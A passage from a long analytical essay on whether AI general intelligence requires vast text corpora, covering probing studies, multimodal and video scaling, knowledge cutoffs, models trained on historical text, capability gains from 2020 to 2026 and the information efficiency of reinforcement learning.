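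To test whether the model tracked the board, the team used a probe. The model has eight layers, and after each move every layer outputs a list of 512 numbers. A probe is a separate, much smaller program that predicts from one of these lists whether a particular square is empty, black or white. The simplest kind scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the 512 numbers and picks the one with the highest score. Researchers set the weights using positions they already know and test the probe on new games. If it predicts well, the numbers contain information about the board.

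Kenneth Li's team recovered the board this way, but they needed a more complicated probe than a weighted sum. The follow-up study *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a weighted sum is enough if the probe predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than the disc's colour.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. A complicated probe might also be partly calculating the board itself from the moves. Bender and Koller had already cited a warning that the choice of probing method can influence the result. Kenneth Li and colleagues therefore changed the numbers inside the model to represent a different board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than the probe alone.

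The Othello experiment refutes the idea that a model trained on text can learn only which words tend to go together. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller's full argument, because the researchers supplied the labels "black" and "white", and nothing connects the model's internal board to real discs. Othello is also an unusually favourable case for learning from text, because the list of moves completely determines the board, while an ordinary document leaves out nearly everything about the scene it describes.

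Learning how a world works from transcripts can also take a lot of data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a collection of 23.8 million artificial Othello games of about 60 moves each, or 1.4 billion moves. A model might need fewer games, but a person can learn the rules in a few minutes.

### What text contributes to later vision

If models learn about the structure of the world from text, that knowledge should help them learn from pictures later. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then connected each model to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns images into numbers a language model can process, and trained the combined models on captioned images and questions about pictures. Models that had first trained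 on more text generally answered questions about pictures better.

With the total fixed at 30 billion tokens of text, visual ability kept improving as the team raised the share of code, mathematics and science to about 75%. A little text about how things look helped, but adding more soon made no difference. This suggests that developers can't replace pictures with more written descriptions.

Han and colleagues concluded that visual reasoning comes mostly from text, while perception, such as reading a sign or a chart, depends more on the vision encoder and the visual training. When they removed perception examples from the visual training, scores on perception tests fell the most. But across 3-billion-parameter models trained on different text mixtures, the average visual score ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, so it is hard to say how much the mixture would matter in a leading model.

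### Training on text and images together

Developers can also train on text and images together from the start. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models this way in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* and found that the Chinchilla formula still applied. The data exponent β was 0.338 for text and 0.339 for image captions, so extra data reduced the error on both at almost the same rate.

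By contrast, *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that as compute grew, its models needed visual data to increase faster than text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found little difference between the two rates. The table shows how much more data each study's exponents imply when compute rises a thousandfold.

| Study | Text | Images, or images with text |
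|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, standard models | 27 times | 27 times (captions) |
| Tong and colleagues, standard models | 39 times | 78 times |
| Tong and colleagues, sparse models | 59 times | 83 times |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse models | 11 times | 9 to 14 times |

The two studies' results probably differ partly because their models predict different things. Shukor and colleagues' models take in images but output only text, while Tong and colleagues' models also generate the images, which contain far more detail than a caption. But the results for text also differ, by a factor of more than five, so the exact figures for vision deserve little confidence.

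Tong and colleagues extrapolate to much larger models. If the best model size N grows with compute C as C^a and the best amount of data grows as C^b, then data grows as N^(b/a). In their standard models, b/a is 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13, for language and 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70, for vision. The ratio of visual data to text therefore grows roughly as N^0.57. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 14 times as much visual data per token of text as one with 1 billion, and a model with a trillion would need 51 times as much. Their exponents for sparse models imply a factor of only about 10 at a trillion active parameters. These are long extrapolations, since the scaling experiments used at most about 10^21 FLOP, roughly a 20,000th of GPT-4's leaked training compute.

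#### Whether images improve a model's use of text

Wu and colleagues trained models on 250 billion text tokens plus up to 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. The extra data left average scores on 16 text tests about the same, but it improved answers to questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words, with larger gains in bigger models. Models can therefore learn some of what text leaves out about space from pictures and use it in text tasks.

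Images were a poor replacement for text, though. Adding 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens reduced the text compute needed to reach the same text loss by only about 10%. Since the model also had to process the images, total compute rose by about 17%. The first 10 multimodal tokens reduced text compute by about 5% and the last 10 by less than 2%, so the benefit was already shrinking.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, compared a model trained on 50 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same text plus 50 billion tokens of images. Adding real photographs increased perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) by 0.075 and adding video increased it by 0.052, while adding images of a single solid colour lowered it by 0.211. A blank red square contains almost no information about the world,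 so a gain in text prediction from adding images doesn't show that the model has learned about the world from them. The researchers think that simple images benefit the shared parts of the network, while complex ones compete with text for its limited capacity.

### Visual errors in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 have trained on images as well as text, and many of their remaining mistakes on easy questions are visual. In November 2026, Google released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 everyday questions. One example in Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

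In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and slightly altered questions. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text, possibly because reasoning can't recover a detail the model missed in the picture. The result fits Han and colleagues' finding that perception depends less on text than reasoning does.

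The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because its makers built it from questions that some model had already answered wrongly. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also starts from tasks that people find easy. Its 2,876 questions cover skills from reading text in an image to following moving objects, and models showed consistent weaknesses on them.

Models now do better than people on some questions about physical space. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out how a scene changes when something in it moves.

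| | Which object is closer, left or right, and similar relations | Whether objects lie within a given distance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 89.5% | 80.6% |

People often answered as if nothing had moved. They got 84% of questions right when the movement didn't affect the answer, but only 68.5% when it did. The comparison with models is rough, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that a model without a body can't reason about physical space.

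Models that handle distances well can still misread a sign, so their visual weakness is uneven. It persists after training on images, so a lack of pictures can't fully explain it. The weakness may not prevent general intelligence, since people born blind are generally intelligent, but a system that often misreads charts would still fail at many office jobs.

### The dispute over video

Boaz Barak suggested video as another source of training data in 2022, and Tong and colleagues argue for it in more detail. They write that "vast quantities of unlabeled video remain largely untapped". Their models process one frame a second, and the vision encoder they use turns each frame into 256 tokens. At that rate, YouTube alone would supply over 2,000 trillion tokens.

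Two experiments suggest that models can learn from video. In the first, a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and about as many of video predicted web text slightly better than a model trained on the text alone, but did slightly worse on an unfamiliar collection of notes. In the second, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion of unlabelled video scored higher than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

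Video helped with a robotics task too. The model is given four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and predicts what the camera will see next. Researchers can use these predictions to plan a route. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion tokens of robot navigation data improved the plans more than doubling the navigation data did. In a separate test with 200 billion training tokens, performance stopped improving once navigation data made up about 1% of the total, which is still 2 billion tokens. The test measured route planning on existing recordings, which is easier than driving a robot around a building.

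The argument against relying on video is that models don't yet learn from it the way they learn from text. Footage of a falling cup doesn't state the conclusions a viewer should draw, as a textbook would. In the experiments by Tong and colleagues, adding half a trillion tokens of video hardly changed the model's text ability, whereas adding as much good text would normally have improved it. They also found that captioned images were essential for answering questions about pictures.

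In an experiment with computer-drawn scenes, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* removed a concept, such as the colour yellow, from everything the model learned to describe but kept it in the images the model learned to generate. The model then couldn't answer questions about yellow objects. But once it trained on descriptions that included yellow, it learned the concept much faster than a model that had never encountered it. Predicting images had taught the model something useful, but it needed further training with language before it could use that knowledge to answer questions. If video works the same way, it could reduce but not eliminate the need for text about the physical world.

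The Chinchilla formula describes how training on more text reduces errors in predicting text, so comparing its requirement with a combined total of text and video tokens is misleading. Thousands of trillions of video tokens could make a model much better at navigation while adding little to its knowledge of law.

Yann LeCun co-authored *Beyond Language Modeling*, but his company AMI Labs is pursuing models that predict video in more abstract terms. The paper's models already do this to some extent, because they predict the vision encoder's summary of each frame instead of its pixels. But that encoder had learned from images paired with text, so the results don't show how much a model could learn from video alone.

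## Tests of what a knowledge cutoff costs

Almost all of GPT-4's training text dates from before October 2021. A model with an old cutoff won't know about later events unless someone supplies the information. It might also be worse at reasoning or using language, if recent text teaches something that older text doesn't. Only weaker reasoning or language use would be a reason to doubt that such a model could be generally intelligent.

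### Predicting text from after the cutoff

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained pairs of 287-million-parameter models on equal amounts of text. One model in each pair was trained only on text up to September 2017, while the other's training text included some from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted new documents from 2018 and 2019. The table gives their perplexity per word (lower is better).

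| Test documents | Model with recent text | Model with text up to September 2017 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| A larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The gap widened as the test documents got newer, and it grew fastest for names and numbers. Making the out-of-date model 60% larger lowered its perplexity overall but didn't slow the decline in its performance as the documents got newer.

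A 16% gap in perplexity is about 0.15 in loss per word, or roughly 0.11 per token. According to the Chinchilla formula, that is about as much as GPT-4 gained from having a larger corpus than GPT-3. But the out-of-date models hadn't become worse at everything, since they could use a new word almost as soon as it had appeared. Words that became common only after the cutoff, such as "Novichok", had a perplexity of 695 the first time they appeared in a document and 76 the second time, if the first was still in the model's context.

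Lazaridou and colleagues also asked models who held various government posts in 2019, and models whose training text ended earlier did much worse. On a different set of questions, each supplied with a news article from 2009, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 out of 1. This is good early evidence that an old cutoff reduces a model's knowledge but not its ability, although these two models could copy the answers from the articles and their cutoffs were only a year apart.

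In a newer study covering a longer period, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web collections, the longest running from 2013 to 2025, and tested every model on every year. Loss rose smoothly with the distance between the training year and the test year, and it rose more when the test year came after the training year than when it came before. Some of this reflects changes in the crawler rather than in what people write. Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled.

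More recent questions aren't always harder. When Thomas and colleagues sorted the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by year, the model did worse on newer material when predicting scientific citations but better when answering questions about the news.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's knowledge can be older than the cutoff its developer states. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested models on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023, and defined a model's effective cutoff as the month whose versions it predicted best. For models trained on the Pile, this was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. The RedPajama models were trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but their effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

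The main reason is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's corpus were versions from before 2023, many of them copied by other websites. Programs that remove duplicates often miss copies that differ by a few characters. Falcon's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from their web corpus, but the model trained only on that corpus still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020.

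The effective cutoff also depends on the source. For New York Times articles, which rarely change after publication, models' effective cutoffs matched the stated ones. A model might therefore know the news up to its official cutoff but give an outdated version of a tax rule. Topic matters too, since Lazaridou and colleagues found that predictions about politics and sport went out of date faster than those about lifestyle. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes several partial cutoffs within a single model, possibly because developers add instructions and examples after pretraining. GPT-4's knowledge of frequently revised information may therefore have been well out of date even in September 2021.

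### Repairing the loss with search and further training

The simplest fix is to give the model the missing information, which works well if the right document is available, as in the test with news articles. Having the model search for it is less reliable. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions drawn from each day's news and found that accuracy fell steadily for later dates. Letting models retrieve articles reduced the decline, but it was still large. However, the test partly measures how well models predict events, so the articles they find may not contain the answer.

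Developers can also continue pretraining on newer text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests this on six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 6 billion or 40 billion tokens of educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. Scores on questions about later news rose by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gain was 0.09, and one model got slightly worse. The smaller, more carefully filtered collection worked about as well as the larger one.

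Scores on questions about events before the cutoff also rose, by 0.027, so not all of this gain was new knowledge. Öncel and colleagues attribute this rise to old pages in the new crawls. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each crawl were new, so the training also repeated older material. Such repetition can limit forgetting. *TiC-LM* (2025) found that models updated on new crawls forgot much of the older ones unless researchers mixed old text back in.

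The same experiment also tested general ability. Each model's average across 13 standard tests, including MMLU and common-sense questions, stayed within 0.01 of where it started. If text from 2024 and 2025 contained something important for reasoning that earlier text lacked, the averages might have risen. But 40 billion tokens is little compared with the 2 to 15 trillion these models had already trained on, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from a larger amount of recent text.

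### Models trained only on historical text

A few groups have trained models with cutoffs a century old. If the date of the text matters for general ability, the effect should be visible in these models.

The largest is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of recent web pages.

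Talkie performed about as well as its twin on tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the overall gap. Poor scans may explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models learned 30% as efficiently from machine-scanned old texts as from versions typed by people, and 70% as efficiently after simple automatic cleaning. Talkie's corpus also covers different subjects from the web, so the comparison with its twin probably overstates how much the cutoff itself hurts performance.

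They then asked these historical models to write short programs in Python, a language created long after the models' cutoff dates. Each model saw a few example programs in its prompt and had 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training text included code, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model made a real but very small inference about a subject absent from its corpus. It saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

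TypewriterLM has an even earlier cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, going through them about 2.6 times. They compared it with other models on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Random guessing scores about 25% on each.

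| Model | Latest text | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Scores rise with the cutoff date, but so does the amount of training text. Mr. Chatterbox had only 2.93 billion tokens of Victorian books, according to Willison, and Talkie had about 90 times as many. Talkie beats GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model trained on web pages, so a model with an old cutoff can beat a newer one. Of these comparisons, only the one with the modern twin holds computation constant.

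The amount of training text can matter more than its period, even for questions about the past. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent earlier periods. On its knowledge questions, the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2%. Talkie beat Gemini only on measures of how authentic its writing looked. For example, the apparent date of its text was off by 12.6 years, compared with 14.9 for Gemini's.

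### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he said existing systems do not generate scientific hypotheses of that calibre. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him as saying a system that passed would be an AGI.

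Elon Musk objected that the Einstein test sets the bar too high. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he argued that Einstein was so exceptional that the test describes superintelligence. The objection is sound if general intelligence means matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because almost nobody could have derived general relativity. NewsNowGR adds that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 was a landmark in mathematics but doesn't meet the standard, which requires a new fundamental theory of physics.

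In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have invented the assumptions. Einstein had very little experimental data to generalise from, so finding patterns in data would not have been enough. Zahavy thinks models would need some simulated experience of the physical world rather than more text.

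There is little direct evidence on this. *Nothing from Something* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment, in which researchers withheld the number zero from models learning arithmetic. Models first trained on ordinary language learned zero faster. Learning zero from examples is far easier than inventing a theory, but the result suggests that text can prepare a model for concepts the text doesn't contain.

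A fair version of Hassabis's test may be impossible with current methods, because so little text from before 1911 is available. Counting each text once, TypewriterLM's corpus is roughly 1% of the size that the leaked figures imply for GPT-4's. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model with only 2.7 billion parameters. Even if the tenfold data saving from the NanoGPT Slowrun carried over, the corpus would be equivalent to about 540 billion fresh tokens, less than twice what GPT-3 was trained on. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, but their estimate is for a 1930 cutoff, so the text would include books that explain general relativity.

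A failure would therefore show little about the effect of the cutoff, since the model would also have had far too little text by modern standards. A success would be much more informative, because if a model derived general relativity from less than one trillion tokens, it would be hard to argue that general intelligence takes hundreds of trillions.

Researchers would first have to rule out leaks, though. Despite filtering, Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Old books often carry modern introductions and footnotes, and a few that mentioned curved spacetime could reveal the answer.

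### How much text a later cutoff adds

A later cutoff also gives developers more text, which would matter if quantity were the main obstacle. Epoch AI's estimate implies that there were 60 to 100 trillion unique tokens of usable public text in 2024. At 7% annual growth, that stock would have been about 49 to 82 trillion tokens in 2021 and 69 to 114 trillion in 2026, so moving the cutoff from 2021 to 2026 would add about 20 to 33 trillion unique tokens.

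FineWeb gives a lower figure. It contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, or about 156 billion per crawl. If 30% to 40% of each crawl is new and there are twelve crawls a year, five years add about 3 to 4 trillion tokens. This covers only English pages that Common Crawl copied and FineWeb includes, so it is probably too low for the whole web.

Five more years of writing add far less than hundreds of trillions of tokens. Growing at 7% a year, the stock of text would take 16 to 24 years from 2024 to reach 300 trillion unique tokens. The cutoff also didn't limit the size of GPT-4's corpus. If the leaked figures are right, OpenAI used at most 6.5 trillion unique tokens, while at least seven times as much usable text already existed in 2021.

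### Machine-written text since 2022

Some of the newer text comes from language models. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-writing detector on two of their web collections. The average probability it assigned to AI authorship was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, then rose sharply. The frequency of phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. Detectors make mistakes, and an average probability isn't a share of pages, so these results are better evidence that machine-written text has increased than of how much there is.

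It is also unclear how much machine-written text harms models. Models can lose rare knowledge when synthetic text replaces human text, but on the web the two are mixed. The average score that FineWeb's quality filter gave to pages stayed nearly constant over the years, though a chatbot's fluent but mistaken article might score well. More direct evidence comes from Öncel and colleagues, whose models did not lose general ability when updated with web text from 2024 and 2025. That text had passed a strict filter for educational value, so unfiltered pages might do more damage. If machine-written text is harmful, a 2021 cutoff would be a small advantage.

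### Whether the date was ever a reason for doubt

The results for Python show how a cutoff could limit ability as well as knowledge. The training text can lack a whole field of skill, and a few examples in a prompt don't make up for it. But a corpus that ends in 2021 includes computer code, modern science and centuries of argument about nearly every other subject. It is hard to think of a skill invented since then that would be as foreign to GPT-4 as programming was to Talkie. The 2021 cutoff limited what GPT-4 knew, but it was not a good reason to doubt that a model could be generally intelligent.

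## What happened to ability and corpus size from 2020 to 2026

If general intelligence takes hundreds of trillions of tokens, models trained on far less should have stopped improving well short of it. Enough models have come out since GPT-3 to check whether that happened.

### Corpora and training compute

Companies that release a model's parameters usually publish how many tokens they trained it on. The companies with the strongest models don't publish their token counts, so outsiders have to estimate them. In this table, "calculated" means six times the active parameters times the tokens.

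| Model | Year | Tokens trained on | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion (published) | 3 × 10^23 (calculated) |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion (published) | 6 × 10^23 (calculated) |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | unknown | 2.6 × 10^24 (estimated) |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 13 trillion (leaked) | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimated) |
| Llama 3, largest version | 2024 | about 15 trillion (published) | 4 × 10^25 (published) |
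| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 36 trillion (published) | 1.3 × 10^23 (calculated) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | about 40 trillion (published) | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion (published) | 2.5 × 10^24 (calculated) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion (published) | 9.7 × 10^24 (calculated) |
| Inkling | 2026 | 45 trillion, including images, audio and video (published) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | unknown | nearly 10^27 (estimated) |

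The DeepSeek figures come from the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives the estimates for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Astra. Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (2026) gives Llama 3's corpus size and reports that The New York Times published the Astra figure in October 2026, using estimates by Epoch AI.

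Published corpora grew 50-fold between GPT-3 and Llama 3 but only threefold in the two years after that. Even the largest is less than a sixth of 300 trillion tokens.

Astra's corpus could be much larger, but we can't determine its size from compute alone. If OpenAI spent 9 × 10^26 FLOP on pretraining, the most efficient corpus would be 55 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 230 trillion at the ratio of 350 that Vladimir Nesov estimated for very sparse models. If half of that compute went to later stages of training instead, these figures fall to 39 trillion and 160 trillion.

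### How much more models can do

The largest change was in mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that in 2021 OpenAI was pleased with a model that scored 55% on simple word problems, when children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. FrontierMath, released later, is a set of extremely hard problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the best score at 2% before OpenAI's o3 model, 24% just after it, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives 94% for September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems.

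On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* says that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and suggested some of the directions. He says that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages and that he does not yet understand all of the arguments.

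Outside mathematics, the most widely used measure is the time horizon, devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to attempt it. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists these results.

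| Model | Released | Time horizon | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | one eighth |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 10 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 45 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 180 times |

Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

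#### Real work and judgment

METR's tasks mostly involve software and are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. The human testers knew little about the projects beforehand, so they probably took longer than someone already doing the job would.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. On real work, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend predicts tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The comparison may understate the models' ability, because employees choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as models improve, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

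Models also fell short on other tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for employees on real tasks from its own work. In November 2026 METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new tests of AI models. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

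Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has suggested that future observers may see Astra as the arrival of AGI, though Business Standard reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* that OpenAI does not formally claim this. If general intelligence means matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks, the results on judgment and office work count against Astra being AGI. Someone who thinks general intelligence takes 300 trillion tokens can therefore still say it hasn't arrived, but it is much harder to maintain that progress would stall without a corpus of that size.

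### Whether ability rose faster than corpus size

The time horizon grew 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, while the newest published corpora are only 2.5 to 3.5 times the size of GPT-4's. This comparison is not decisive, because time horizon is measured in hours and corpus size in tokens, and Anthropic has not published the size of Opus's corpus.

DeepSeek's models are better evidence, because the company published both their corpus sizes and their scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4 reportedly did, with less than half the pretraining compute. In its strongest reasoning mode, it beats GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests, and GPT-5.2 was released almost three years after GPT-4. DeepSeek estimates that it is three to six months behind the leading models.

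DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about as much compute to pretrain as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-3.5, yet with enough time to reason, it performs about as well as GPT-5.2 on the same kind of test. It does worse than V4-Pro on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size.

The growth in the corpus seems too small to explain this. Under the Chinchilla formula, going from 13 trillion to 33 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.01 to 0.02, while going from GPT-3's corpus to GPT-4's lowered it by 0.10 to 0.15. The newer corpus may also be better, and a model can gain many rare skills with only a small change in loss. But V4-Pro uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, against a reported 280 billion for GPT-4, so the formula predicts a somewhat higher loss for V4-Pro. Something the formula leaves out must account for most of the improvement.

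### How reinforcement learning makes its own data

The most important addition was probably reinforcement learning. A developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation or code that must pass tests. The model tries the problem many times, writing out its reasoning, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes reinforcement learning as a way of making synthetic data. The developer spends compute to find good solutions, then trains the model to predict them, much as it learned to predict web pages. If a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, then 1,000 attempts at each of 10,000 problems will produce around 10,000 correct solutions that no person wrote. If it succeeds only once in a billion attempts, the same number of attempts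 will probably produce no correct solutions to reinforce.

That is why developers also need human experts to write new tasks, rules for scoring them, and example solutions that raise the model's chance of success above zero. Patel points to job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic securities filings, and consultants who write exemplary market research.

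Google DeepMind expanded a limited supply of problems to train AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean. In 2024 there weren't enough problems in Lean, so DeepMind trained another network to translate a million from ordinary language, according to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems*. Many translations were imperfect, but they still gave AlphaProof something to prove or disprove. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that training used about 80 million formal statements. When AlphaProof meets a hard problem, it also generates millions of variants and practises on them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, and AlphaGeometry2, a separate DeepMind system for geometry, solved a fourth.

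If each of those statements were 100 tokens long, the 80 million would total 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of GPT-4's reported corpus. The attempted proofs would be far longer, but the system generated those itself.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning more broadly. It trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, first on selected examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. This model wrote its own answers and learned to assign probabilities closer to a specialist's.

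Reinforcement learning also taught models to use longer reasoning, which can improve results without further training. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test, which removes its reasoning after every move. The same model, trained on the same corpus, scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep that reasoning.

### Ord's calculation

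Reinforcement learning produces a lot of text but very little information per unit of compute. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates the difference in bits.

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. A model that knows nothing has to choose among 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, so seeing the right one supplies about 16 bits. Later in training, most tokens are fairly easy to guess, and Ord estimates that each supplies about 3 bits.

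In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a signal of whether it succeeded. That signal provides at most one bit of information, and only provides the full bit if success and failure were equally likely. If the model already succeeds 99% of the time, an attempt provides only 0.08 bits on average.

| Training | Tokens written before feedback | Information per token, at most |
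|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | 1 | 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on software tasks that take a person over an hour | 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

The last two rows are 30,000 and 3 million times lower than the first. Ord gives the overall reduction as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The episode lengths are rough guesses, based on the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and the number of tokens METR allowed o3 to use.

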